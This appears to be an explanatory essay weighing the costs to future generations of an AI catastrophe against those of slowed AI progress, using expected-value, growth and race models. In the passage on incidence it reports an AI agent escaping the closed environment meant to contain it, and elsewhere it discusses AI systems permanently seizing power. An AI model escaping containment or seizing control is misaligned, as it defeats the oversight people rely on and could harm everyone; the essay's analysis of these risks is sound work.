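# How the costs of AI catastrophe and of slowed progress fall on future generations

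## Two claims about what future generations stand to lose

Companies and governments are deciding how fast to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can match or outdo people at most kinds of work. Such systems could make people much richer and healthier, but some of the researchers who build them think they could also kill everyone. The effects of the decision could last for centuries, so many of those who gain or lose by it belong to future generations, meaning people born after the decision.

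Both sides of the dispute over how fast to develop AI appeal to the interests of future generations. The missed-danger claim is that if people today go ahead with an AI that turns out to be catastrophic, later generations lose their whole future. The slowed-progress claim is that if people today hold back an AI that would have been safe, later generations end up poorer and sicker than they had to be, by a margin that may grow over time.

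Often the same person accepts both claims in part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because of what AI could do for medicine, science and poverty, but he also argued for slowing down enough to get through the dangerous period safely. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported a similar view from the head of OpenAI: Altman thinks it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also wants limits on how smart it gets. So the disagreement is mostly about how much weight each cost deserves.

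The choice is under public debate in late 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied in public that Coxon was right. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quoted Hubinger's personal estimate that AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. That number is one informed person's judgement, not based on a record of past cases. Public attention to AI risk then surged, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, and the heads of leading AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits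 to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In Congress, three members of the House have drafted a SAFE AI Act, under which a federal office could order companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rated it the strongest of three bills on advanced AI. It has one Republican backer. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt work almost immediately after the bill passed, but most of the measures would start only after 18 months.

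### Missed dangers and false alarms

Someone deciding whether to go ahead with a risky AI system can make two kinds of mistake. A *missed danger* is going ahead with AI that turns out to be catastrophic, and a *false alarm* is holding back AI that would have been safe.

| | The AI would have been safe | The AI would have been catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| **People go ahead** | Benefits arrive early | Missed danger |
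| **People hold back** | False alarm | Catastrophe averted, or only put off |

With the same information, a test can miss fewer dangerous AI systems only by raising more false alarms about safe ones, and vice versa. Suppose 10 of 100 systems are dangerous. A strict test that holds back 9 of the dangerous systems and 18 of the 90 safe ones misses one danger and raises 18 false alarms. A looser test that holds back 6 dangerous systems and 5 safe ones misses four dangers and raises five false alarms. Only a test that better distinguishes dangerous systems from safe ones can reduce both errors. The example makes the real situation look better than it is in one respect, because it assumes that all 100 systems get tested, whereas a single missed danger that killed everyone would end the series early.

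The errors also differ in how easy they are to detect. A catastrophic missed danger would be obvious to any survivors, but a false alarm may stay hidden for good, because nobody runs the system and sees that it was harmless. In one small example, Landymore reported that Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the quality of its alignment work. If the model would have been safe without the extra work, the delay is a false alarm, and people lose several weeks of whatever good the model does. Anthropic will probably never learn whether it would have been safe. A good outcome wouldn't settle the matter for a developer that rushed ahead either, since it might just have been lucky.

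### Who pays, as opposed to who decides

Economists use the word *incidence* for who a tax ends up making poorer, as distinct from who hands it over. Suppose the law requires shops to pay a dollar of tax on every bottle of a drink that used to sell for ten dollars. If the shops then raise the price to $10.80, customers bear 80 cents of the tax and shops bear 20, even though the shops send in the whole dollar.

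The split depends on which party can more easily change what it does. For a small tax in a competitive market,

buyers' share = e_s / (e_s + e_d)

where e_s is the percentage by which sellers cut the amount they offer when the price they receive falls by 1%, and e_d is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price they pay rises by 1%. If e_s is 2 and e_d is 0.5, buyers bear 2/2.5, or 80%. The sellers can easily turn to other goods and the buyers are stuck, so most of the tax lands on the buyers.

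The formula does not carry over to AI, because no market price links the living and the unborn, but we can still ask who ends up bearing a cost. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. Its leaders say that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI bore that cost first, but who ultimately bore it depends on what other companies did. If rivals picked up the customers and the research, the world as a whole may have lost almost nothing, and the cost stayed with OpenAI's shareholders. If the whole industry had paused as well, patients waiting for new medicines might have borne part of the cost, and so might people born decades later if the lost time was never made up.

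Later generations are the least able to protect their own interests. They cannot vote against a government that risks their future, or for one that would build AI faster. They also cannot bargain. A neighbour who stands to lose from a factory can offer its owner money to move it, but people who do not exist yet have nothing to offer and no way to offer it. If they ever come to exist, they can object in court or in a newspaper only after the decision has taken effect. Parents and grandparents represent them to some extent, though few people plan more than two or three generations ahead.

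Anyone who speaks for future generations can choose which of their interests to argue for, and people who don't yet exist can't correct that choice. This applies equally to both claims, so readers should be a little suspicious of both. An executive who wants to build AI quickly can cite the cures that later people would miss, and a campaigner who wants a ban can cite the lives those people would never have. The only way to check either claim is to examine its premises.

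### Catastrophe and expected value

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of what the future could have held. A war or plague that killed a tenth of humanity would be horrific, but it would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild, as nobody could after extinction. People born centuries later might live much as they would have anyway. The definition also covers futures in which people survive but can never recover, for instance because AI systems, or a few people who control them, have permanently seized power and left everyone else with very little. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, than surrender humanity's control over its future. Such a surrender would be an existential catastrophe only if people could never undo it and lost nearly everything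 as a result.

Since nobody knows whether a given system is safe, comparing the two claims requires probabilities. The usual tool is *expected value*, the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that holding back leads for certain to a future worth 100, while going ahead has a 90% chance of leading to a future worth 110 and a 10% chance of leading to extinction, worth 0. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 0 = 99, so holding back is slightly better. If the risk of extinction is 5% instead, going ahead is worth 104.5 and becomes the better choice, so the answer can depend on a difference of five percentage points in a probability that nobody can measure. Some philosophers also doubt that averaging is the right rule for a gamble that humanity can take only once and cannot survive losing, but most of those who have put numbers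 on the question use expected value.

### What a year of life is worth

The result depends heavily on what the numbers measure. If they measured income, a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of making everyone a hundred times richer would have an expected value of 0.1 × 100 = 10, against 1 for staying as we are. Hardly anyone would take that gamble, because money is a poor measure of what people lose when they die.

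Economists therefore count *wellbeing*, which they also call utility. It measures how good a year of life is for the person living it, on a scale where being dead is zero. This lets them compare a lost life with a lost pay rise. A year falls below zero if it is so bad that the person living it would be better off dead.

Income raises wellbeing, but each extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. *Curvature*, written γ (gamma), measures how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer. A standard formula is

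wellbeing = 6 + (c^(1−γ) − 1) / (1−γ)

where c is income as a multiple of today's average. At γ = 1 the fraction has no value, because its bottom line is zero, and economists put the natural logarithm of c in its place. Each doubling of income then adds the same amount, about 0.69, whether it takes someone from one times today's income to two or from fifty to a hundred. At γ = 2 the formula simplifies to 7 − 1/c. Today's year, with c = 1, is worth 6. Doubling income brings it to 6.5, doubling again adds only 0.25, and no income, however large, lifts a year above 7.

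| Income (today = 1) | Wellbeing at γ = 1 | Wellbeing at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 7.39 | 6.75 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.90 |
| 100 | 10.61 | 6.99 |

The 6 is also a choice, and it sets how much a year of life counts relative to a little extra income. At today's income, a 1% rise for one year adds about 0.01 on either curve, so the year itself counts for as much as six hundred such rises. With these values, the gamble on a hundredfold income is no longer attractive. Its expected value is 0.1 × 10.61, or about 1.1, at γ = 1 and 0.7 at γ = 2, compared with 6 for declining the gamble.

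At γ = 2, the formula gives a year lived on one-seventh of today's average income a value of zero, the same as being dead, yet a great many people have lived on less and clearly preferred to go on living. The formula is safer to use for people richer than today's average than for the poor. It also counts only income, so a cure for cancer affects the result only if someone adds the extra years of life separately.

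### Four questions that decide between the claims

Amodei argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on what developers and governments do, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. If he is right, slowing down lowers the total risk when somebody uses the extra time well. But Stanciuc described researchers who see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. A slowdown that only hands the lead to a less careful developer, or moves the same danger to a later year, would delay progress for later generations without making them safer.

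The value of extra income to future people, who may already be richer than anyone today, depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. If γ = 1, faster growth keeps improving lives indefinitely. If γ = 2, most of the gain comes from the first few doublings of income, so the slowed-progress claim has to rest more on longer and healthier lives than on money.

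Some economists give a year of good life less weight simply because it comes later. Even a small annual discount leaves the distant future with almost no weight in the total. Both claims depend on how much the distant future counts, though not equally.

Slowing AI progress over a false alarm would leave future generations poorer than they might have been. Extinction would prevent them from existing, and philosophers disagree about whether people who are never born can lose anything.

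## The claim that future generations pay for a missed AI danger

The missed-danger claim depends on four premises:

1. A catastrophe caused by AI could end the human future or cut it short for good.
2. That future holds far more wellbeing than the present.
3. The people who choose the pace of AI collect the gains in their own lifetimes and give little weight to losses that come later.
4. Slowing down lowers the chance of catastrophe instead of only postponing it.

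### What a catastrophe would end

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone, and he thought the second many times worse. If 99% of today's population died, about 80 million people would remain, and over the centuries they could rebuild and have billions of descendants. Killing the last 1% would also prevent all those later lives.

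Estimates of the danger are high. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, from all causes, at one in six. The median estimate among experts at a 2008 conference in Oxford was a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100. These are personal judgements, like Hubinger's figure for AI, but the first premise requires only a real possibility. If the future is as valuable as the second premise implies, a much smaller chance would still matter.

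Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AI systems that outlived us. If such systems could have good lives, the end of humanity might not end everything of value. The calculations below nevertheless assign no value to anything after human extinction.

### Ten million years of delay

The best-known argument for the second premise starts from what is lost by going slowly. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that a technologically advanced humanity could settle other star systems and support vast numbers of people living happy lives. Each year of delay means one less year of such lives, and he estimated the loss at many trillions of possible lives per second.

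Bostrom concluded that people who want to maximise total wellbeing should care far more about safety than about speed, because reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

The derivation is short. Let L be the number of years that the good future would last and S the chance that humanity reaches it. If every year is equally valuable, the expected future is worth S × L. Now suppose that humanity waits T years and by doing so raises its chance by one percentage point. The stars burn out on the same date whatever we do, so the wait shortens the good future to L − T. The two options are equally good when

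(S + 0.01) × (L − T) = S × L, which gives T = 0.01 × L / (S + 0.01)

Galaxies last for billions of years, so we can take L to be one billion years. If the extra percentage point raises the chance of survival from 99% to 100%, T is 1% of L, or 10 million years. If it raises the chance from 80% to 81%, T is about 12.3 million years, because a delay loses less in expectation when survival is less likely.

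On the same assumptions, a ten-year pause does more good than harm if it lowers the risk by more than about one in a hundred million. If the risk from AI is 10%, the pause would have to remove only a ten-millionth of that risk.

The argument depends on the total view, on which an outcome is better the greater its sum of wellbeing, including that of people whose existence depends on the choice. Philosophers dispute this view, and Bostrom himself was much more favorable to speed in a 2026 paper that counts only people now alive. The argument also gives a year in the distant future the same weight as this one, and it assumes that the good future will last a billion years once humanity gets past the danger.

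### If the danger never goes away

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, attacked the assumption about duration. He granted the total view and the use of expected value, and asked what happens if humanity keeps facing existential risks century after century. He took his starting model from Ord and from Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human existence has the same value v, each carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing after extinction has any value. The next century counts only if humanity survives it, so it contributes (1 − r)v. The one after contributes (1 − r)²v, and so on. The whole series adds up to

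value of the future = v(1 − r) / r

The future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%. Bostrom's billion years would be ten million centuries.

Now suppose that we can remove a fraction f of this century's risk and have no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If humanity does survive it, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. The gain is therefore

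f × r × v/r = f × v

The r cancels out because a higher risk leaves more to remove but a shorter expected future to save. If the risk is 20%, halving it raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%. Surviving is worth 5v, so the extra ten percentage points are worth 0.5v, or the value of half a century. If the risk is 2%, halving it raises the chance of survival by only one point, but surviving is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.5v.

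An absolute cut in risk is worth less when the risk is higher, which is awkward for people who think the danger is high. A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.01 × v/r, or 0.05v at a risk of 20%. That equals five years of human existence at today's level, compared with ten million years in Bostrom's calculation.

Both results use the same arithmetic and differ only in how long humanity can expect to last. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) disputes Bostrom's later claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. Bostrom assumed that a billion people at a time would live on Earth for a billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives. But for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, the risk must stay below about 1.8 in a million in each of ten million centuries.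 That is about a hundred thousand times lower than a risk of 20% per century. So a cut that looks tiny when spread over the whole future requires an enormous and lasting drop in the risk per century.

Thorstad then recalculated several well-known estimates of how many people will live in the future, including some by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill.

| Scenario | Lives with no catastrophe | Risk 20% per century | Risk 1% | Risk 0.1% |
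|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only (Bostrom) | 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹² |
| Solar System (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ | 10²² |
| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |

The values in the lower rows still look huge because they are calculated as if settlement were complete from the first century. At a risk of 20%, humanity would probably go extinct long before it filled the Solar System.

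The number of people may also shrink without any catastrophe. Fertility has fallen from over five births per woman in 1965 to about 2.3. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if it settles at 1.66, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever live. Their projection assumes that present habits last for many centuries, and better technology might reverse the trend, but the huge estimates of how many people are still to come depend on such a reversal.

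A defender of the second premise can reply that later centuries will be better than this one, which does strengthen their case. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f × v/r. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is then worth 0.5v, five times as much as if all centuries had equal value. If value grows with the square of the time, the same cut is worth 4.5v. At a risk of 0.2%, those figures are 50v and about 50,000v, so growth in value makes the most difference for people who think the danger is low.

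Exponential growth could make the sum infinite, because the value of each century would rise faster than the chance of reaching it falls. *High risk, low reward*, the later journal version of the argument, rejects this as implausible. An average income of $12,000, growing by 2.1% a year, would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. Wellbeing also doesn't keep pace with income. If the curvature γ is 2, the value of a year of life has an upper limit, so the value of a century can keep growing only through more people or longer lives.

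Suppose instead that safety work done now also lowers the risk in every later century. From a starting risk of 20% per century, a 10% cut in every century is worth 0.56v, and a 90% cut is worth 45v. Even the basic result, 0.1v for a 10% cut in this century's risk alone, equals ten years of life for everyone on Earth. A ten-year standstill in progress would do much less harm than losing those years, because people would go on living at the level they had already reached. Thorstad's objection defeats the claim that safety outweighs everything else by a factor of millions, but leaves open whether safety outweighs a slowdown of a few years.

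### The time of perils

The main reply to Thorstad is that the risk won't stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" that a civilisation enters when its technology becomes able to destroy it, and leaves if it learns to manage that technology. On this view, the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive this period. If this *time-of-perils hypothesis* is true, the second premise holds, because surviving the next century or two would open up a very long future.

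In Thorstad's version the risk is r for N centuries and r_l from then on. The safe period, once reached, is worth V_safe = v(1 − r_l)/r_l. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

The first part is never more than f × v. The second part is the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe period. For a 10% cut in a 20% risk the formula gives the following values, in centuries of human existence:

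| Risk per century afterwards | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 27 | 0.1 |

So the danger has to be short and the safety afterwards very good. *High risk, low reward* compares two people who each face a 20% daily chance of dying. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long life, so it makes sense for that person to spend heavily on surviving. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so it makes more sense to enjoy the time left.

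Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. People think the risk is high today because of new technology, and there will be more new technology later. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but neither explained how wisdom could cut the risk a thousandfold. Thorstad considered a case where nations unite and act for all of humanity. A country with 5% of the world's people would then act for twenty times as many people as before, so safety would matter about twenty times as much to it. For India and China, each with more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold.

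Others expect wealth to bring safety. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model in which richer people gain little from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they move workers and research into safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objected that the model ties risk to how much people consume, whereas the dangers that worry people most come from technology itself. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. And the model's result depends on societies dividing their resources optimally, which they rarely do when the benefits go to other countries and later generations.

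Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimated the total risk from natural causes at only one in ten thousand per century. An engineered plague or a hostile AI could still reach people on Mars.

These doubts have little bearing on the case that matters most here, because Thorstad set aside the idea that AI itself ends the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage every other risk. If most of today's danger comes from the one step of building AI more capable than people, humanity might pass through it within decades, as in the first column of the table. Even a small chance that the danger is temporary greatly raises the value of reducing it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the danger lasts one century and then falls to 0.01%, and a 95% chance that it stays at 20% for ever. The 10% cut is then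 worth 0.05 × 200v + 0.95 × 0.1v, or about 10v, a hundred times its value in the constant-risk model.

Nearly all of that value comes from the unlikely optimistic case. Many people would accept the result if that case had a 5% chance of being true. If the chance were one in a million, and the safe future correspondingly longer, the same arithmetic would make the answer depend on a possibility that almost nobody believes in, and many philosophers reject reasoning of that kind. Anyone who relies on the optimistic case also has to explain how the risk would stay at one in ten thousand per century forever, when people could still build newer AI systems and deadlier weapons. A single power strong enough to prevent that might itself be the permanent loss of control that counts as an existential catastrophe.

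### Why developers would run the risk

According to the third premise, the people who choose the pace of AI give little weight to later losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a market failure in which private companies have less reason to spend money preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace back to its source. Harm to people who do not yet exist is an extreme case of delayed harm.

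Yet extinction would also kill the people who made the decision. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, counted only people already alive. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's average income. Even selfish executives should care about a risk that large. The third premise therefore needs an explanation of why developers who fear for their own lives would still go ahead.

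*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of disaster but delays AGI. In the model, as more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the risk of disaster rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

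A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Ten firms are equally likely to win a prize worth 100. AGI has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, in which case every firm loses 60, whether or not it took part. A firm that races expects to gain 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8 from the prize and lose 0.2 × 60 = 12 from catastrophe, for a net loss of 4. A firm that drops out while the other nine continue gives up the 8 and still expects to lose the 12, so it is better off racing, even though all ten would be better off if none did. With five firms, each expects a net gain of 16 − 12 = 4. The gain becomes a loss at seven firms. In the real model, adding firms does more harm because it also raises the risk.

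Dziuda's reasoning, in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), is that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result about when to deploy AGI. Every player's payoff includes the loss from a catastrophe, so the loss cancels out of the choice, and a bigger catastrophe does not deter the race.

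Executives have described the same trap. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all his competitors paused too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei said that he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In the paper's model, two firms advance a technology that may destroy both their businesses. If its rival has stopped, a firm keeps going as long as the next step's percentage gain in profits exceeds the added risk of disaster. For example, it takes a step that would raise its profits by 3% and carries a 2% chance of disaster. The firm can lose only its own future profits, which it also discounts for time.

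The race models explain why firms take more risk than they would like. They explain much less about later generations, because the payoffs that drive the race belong to the firms. In the example with five firms, the race brings them a total expected gain of 20. Suppose a catastrophe would also cause a loss of 1,000 to everyone else, living and unborn. Their expected loss is 200, ten times the firms' gain. But safe AI would also bring other people benefits that the firms cannot charge for, and if those were worth more than 225, the race would be a net gain overall. The firms' calculation includes neither number, so it can't show whether later generations gain or lose.

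Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the problem would remain if the firms cooperated. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes the best human scientists. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. The 75% comes from a scenario by another group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. The calibration also assumes the fourth premise, since safety knowledge accumulates while the labs go slowly. The slower pace reflects only the labs' own gains and losses. Including the losses of later generations would favour going slower still, while including the customers who want the technology now would favour going faster. If only one lab held back, its rivals would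 slow down only part of the way.

Governments could correct the firms' calculation, but they also leave people out. If a country has a twentieth of the world's people, a government that counts only its own living citizens counts about a twentieth of the harm to the living. How much it misses by also ignoring the unborn depends on how the argument between Bostrom and Thorstad is resolved. In the constant-risk model, counting every later century raises the loss from v to v/r, a factor of 1/r. That factor is 1,000 if the risk is 0.1% per century, but only five if the risk is 20%. In the second case, ignoring living foreigners is the larger mistake, because it understates the harm to the living by a factor of about 20.

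## The claim that future generations pay for slowed progress

The economist Tyler Cowen (2007) argued in *Caring about the Distant Future* that if later people count as much as we do, governments should aim for the fastest economic growth they can sustain. Growth compounds, so a small difference in the yearly rate eventually makes an enormous difference to how people live.

Cowen noted that if the American economy had grown one percentage point more slowly each year between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans. At 5% annual growth, a country's income per person rises from $500 to $25,000 in just over 80 years, while at 1% it takes 393 years. If two societies start equally rich and one grows one percentage point faster each year, it will be three times as rich as the other after 110 years, or after about 55 years if it grows two points faster.

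The argument depends on a link between money and wellbeing, which Cowen deliberately left loose. Nobody can measure wellbeing well enough to say what a 2% pay rise does for it. But people in rich countries today clearly live better than Western Europeans did in the late nineteenth century, when life expectancy was about forty and typhoid was common even among the rich. Growth produces lasting differences of that size over a century or two, and Cowen thinks these outweigh one-time costs to people now alive. He later developed the argument in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). In an interview quoted in Kling's *Tyler Cowen's Philosophical Opus*, he said that the gains from faster compound growth "really do just overwhelm anything else in the calculation."

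Happiness surveys seem to count against Cowen's case for growth. Once a country's average income passes roughly $10,000 a year, further growth is only weakly linked to how happy people say they are. Cowen replied that surveys reach only the living, so they miss one of growth's main benefits, keeping people alive. Rich people may also set a higher bar before they call themselves very happy. The reply about survival is convincing for the past but less so for people ten or a hundred times richer than we are, as most future people will be if growth continues.

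Cowen also requires that growth respect human rights, that it include things official statistics leave out, such as leisure and the state of the environment, and that it last. The Shah of Iran modernised his country quickly until a revolution overthrew him, and Cowen thinks a more cautious policy would probably have produced more growth in the end. An AI boom that ended in catastrophe would also fail the last condition. Cowen accepts that the case for growth gets weaker the less time humanity has left, since if the world were going to end tomorrow, we might as well enjoy what we have instead of investing it. Anyone who shares his premises therefore also has a strong reason to prevent extinction, and has to ask how much growth to give up for how much safety.

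### Standstills and permanent slowdowns

In a *standstill*, progress stops for some years and then resumes at its previous rate, whereas in a *permanent slowdown* it continues at a lower rate. Cowen used light bulbs to make a similar distinction. Inventing a longer-lasting bulb brings much the same benefit every year, while a laboratory that speeds up the discovery of better bulbs brings a benefit that keeps growing.

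Income that grows 2% a year multiplies by about 7.2 in a century, compared with about 2.7 at 1%. If an economy growing at 2% stands still for five years and then resumes that rate, income is about 9% lower at every later date, because it is always five years behind where it would have been. The table shows how far income falls below a steady 2% path.

| Years from now | Five-year standstill | Growth of 1% for good |
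|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% lower | 9% lower |
| 50 | 9% lower | 39% lower |
| 100 | 9% lower | 63% lower |
| 500 | 9% lower | 99% lower |

After ten years, incomes would be too similar to distinguish the temporary slowdown from the permanent one, but after five hundred years the permanent slowdown would leave people with about 1/140 of the income they would otherwise have had.

Economists disagree about whether a temporary shock can do permanent damage. In Robert Solow's standard growth model, published in 1956, an economy that loses factories or savings grows back to its old path, and only slower technological progress can lower long-run growth. In models with *increasing returns*, a larger economy produces more new ideas, and those ideas make it grow faster, so a loss today lowers growth for a long time. Cowen argues that we needn't be sure which model is right. If there is some chance that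 a cost lowers the growth rate for good, the expected loss includes that chance multiplied by the very large loss that would follow.

Solow's model gives less reason to expect a full recovery from a pause in AI research than from an earthquake. An earthquake destroys capital, which can be rebuilt, but a pause holds back technology itself, so the economy would return to a growth path behind the one it would otherwise have followed.

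### What the lost income is worth

To compare these gaps with a risk of extinction, we need to convert them into wellbeing. Suppose that the population stays the same size, that humanity will last another 10,000 years, and that a year of wellbeing counts the same whenever it comes. A five-year standstill then adds five years at today's level and cuts off the last five years, which would have been the best. So

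cost of a standstill of T years = T × (wellbeing in the final years − wellbeing today)

At a curvature of γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/income, which is 6 at today's income of 1 and almost 7 once people are hundreds of times richer. The five-year standstill therefore reduces welfare by 5 × (7 − 6) = 5 units per member of the population, less than the value of one year of present-day life. The growth rate doesn't affect this loss, because it changes only how soon the value of a year gets close to 7. A 1% chance of extinction now means an expected loss of 1% of 10,000 years worth about 7 each, or about 700 units.

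On the logarithmic curve (γ = 1), a year is worth 6 plus the logarithm of income. If income grows continuously at 2%, that logarithm rises by 0.02 a year and reaches 200 in the final year. The standstill therefore loses 5 × 200 = 1,000 units. The whole future is worth 1,060,000 units, with 60,000 from the constant 6 and 1,000,000 from growth, so a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 10,600 units.

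If growth slows permanently from 2% to 1%, the total loss depends on γ. At γ = 2 it is only about 50 units, because yearly utility still approaches 7, but more slowly. At γ = 1 the yearly loss grows for 10,000 years and adds up to 500,000 units, equal to the expected loss from a 47% chance of extinction.

That last figure assumes 2% growth for 10,000 years, the sort of path that Thorstad rejected as implausible. A more modest case caps income at the level it would reach after a thousand years of 2% growth, which is still almost 500 million times today's. With slower growth, people reach that level a thousand years later. The table gives the costs in units per member of the population.

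| | γ = 2 | γ = 1, no limit | γ = 1, income limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year standstill | 5 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Growth falls from 2% to 1% | 50 | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% chance of extinction now | 700 | 10,600 | 2,500 |

In each column, a five-year standstill does much less harm than a 1% chance of extinction. A permanent slowdown does much more harm than that chance if γ = 1, but much less if γ = 2. The slowed-progress claim is therefore strongest when the slowdown is permanent and extra income keeps its value for people who are already very rich.

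The comparison also depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. With Thorstad's constant risk of 20% per century, the loss from a 1% chance of immediate extinction is only about 31 units at γ = 2 and 67 at γ = 1. The loss from a five-year standstill is about 4.5 units at γ = 2 and 45 at γ = 1. So someone who expects the risk to stay high forever and uses the logarithmic curve (γ = 1) should regard the two losses as fairly similar.

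The curvature also determines who bears the loss from a standstill. At γ = 2 and 2% growth, about 60% of the loss falls within the next fifty years and 86% within the next century, so it lands mostly on people now alive and on their children and grandchildren. People born much later are so rich that the loss barely affects them. At γ = 1, about 1% of the loss falls in each of the hundred centuries, so later generations bear nearly all of it.

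People who start out poor lose more from slowed progress. At γ = 2, a year is worth 3 units to a population on a quarter of today's average income, so it loses 5 × (7 − 3) = 20 units in a five-year standstill, compared with 5 units for a population on the average income.

The calculation so far leaves out longer lives. Taylor (2026), in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, suggested that health gains from AI research could matter more for human wellbeing than AI's effect on growth, and raised the possibility of several more decades of healthy life for the average person. If the number of births stays the same while lives lengthen from 80 years to 100, the population ends up a quarter larger. At γ = 2, a five-year standstill then loses 5 × (1.25 × 7 − 6), or about 14 units, nearly three times the loss from income alone. A 1% chance of extinction now carries an expected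 loss of about 870 units, so it is still the larger loss, though an average of this kind hides the people who would die while waiting for a cure.

### If progress brings the end closer

The standstill formula assumed that humanity would end on a fixed date. Toby Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024) examines what happens without that assumption. Ord imagined a burst of progress that moved everything, including science, institutions and moral norms, forward by a year, and asked whether this would make the world better.

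If the end date is fixed, for instance because the sun burns out, the burst replaces a year at today's quality of life with a year at the final quality. If quality rises from 1 today to 2 at the end, the gain is 2 minus 1, or 1.

If progress itself brings about humanity's end, the result reverses. Ord's example is a technology that inevitably leads to extinction soon after somebody discovers it. Moving progress forward by a year then moves extinction forward by a year too. Humanity skips the year worth 1 and gains nothing in return, a net loss of 1. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the great songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

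A standstill has the opposite effects. It costs 1 per year if the end date is fixed and gains 1 per year if the end waits for progress. Nobody knows which is true, but we can ask how likely the second case must be before a standstill does more good than harm. That probability is

(final wellbeing − present wellbeing) / final wellbeing

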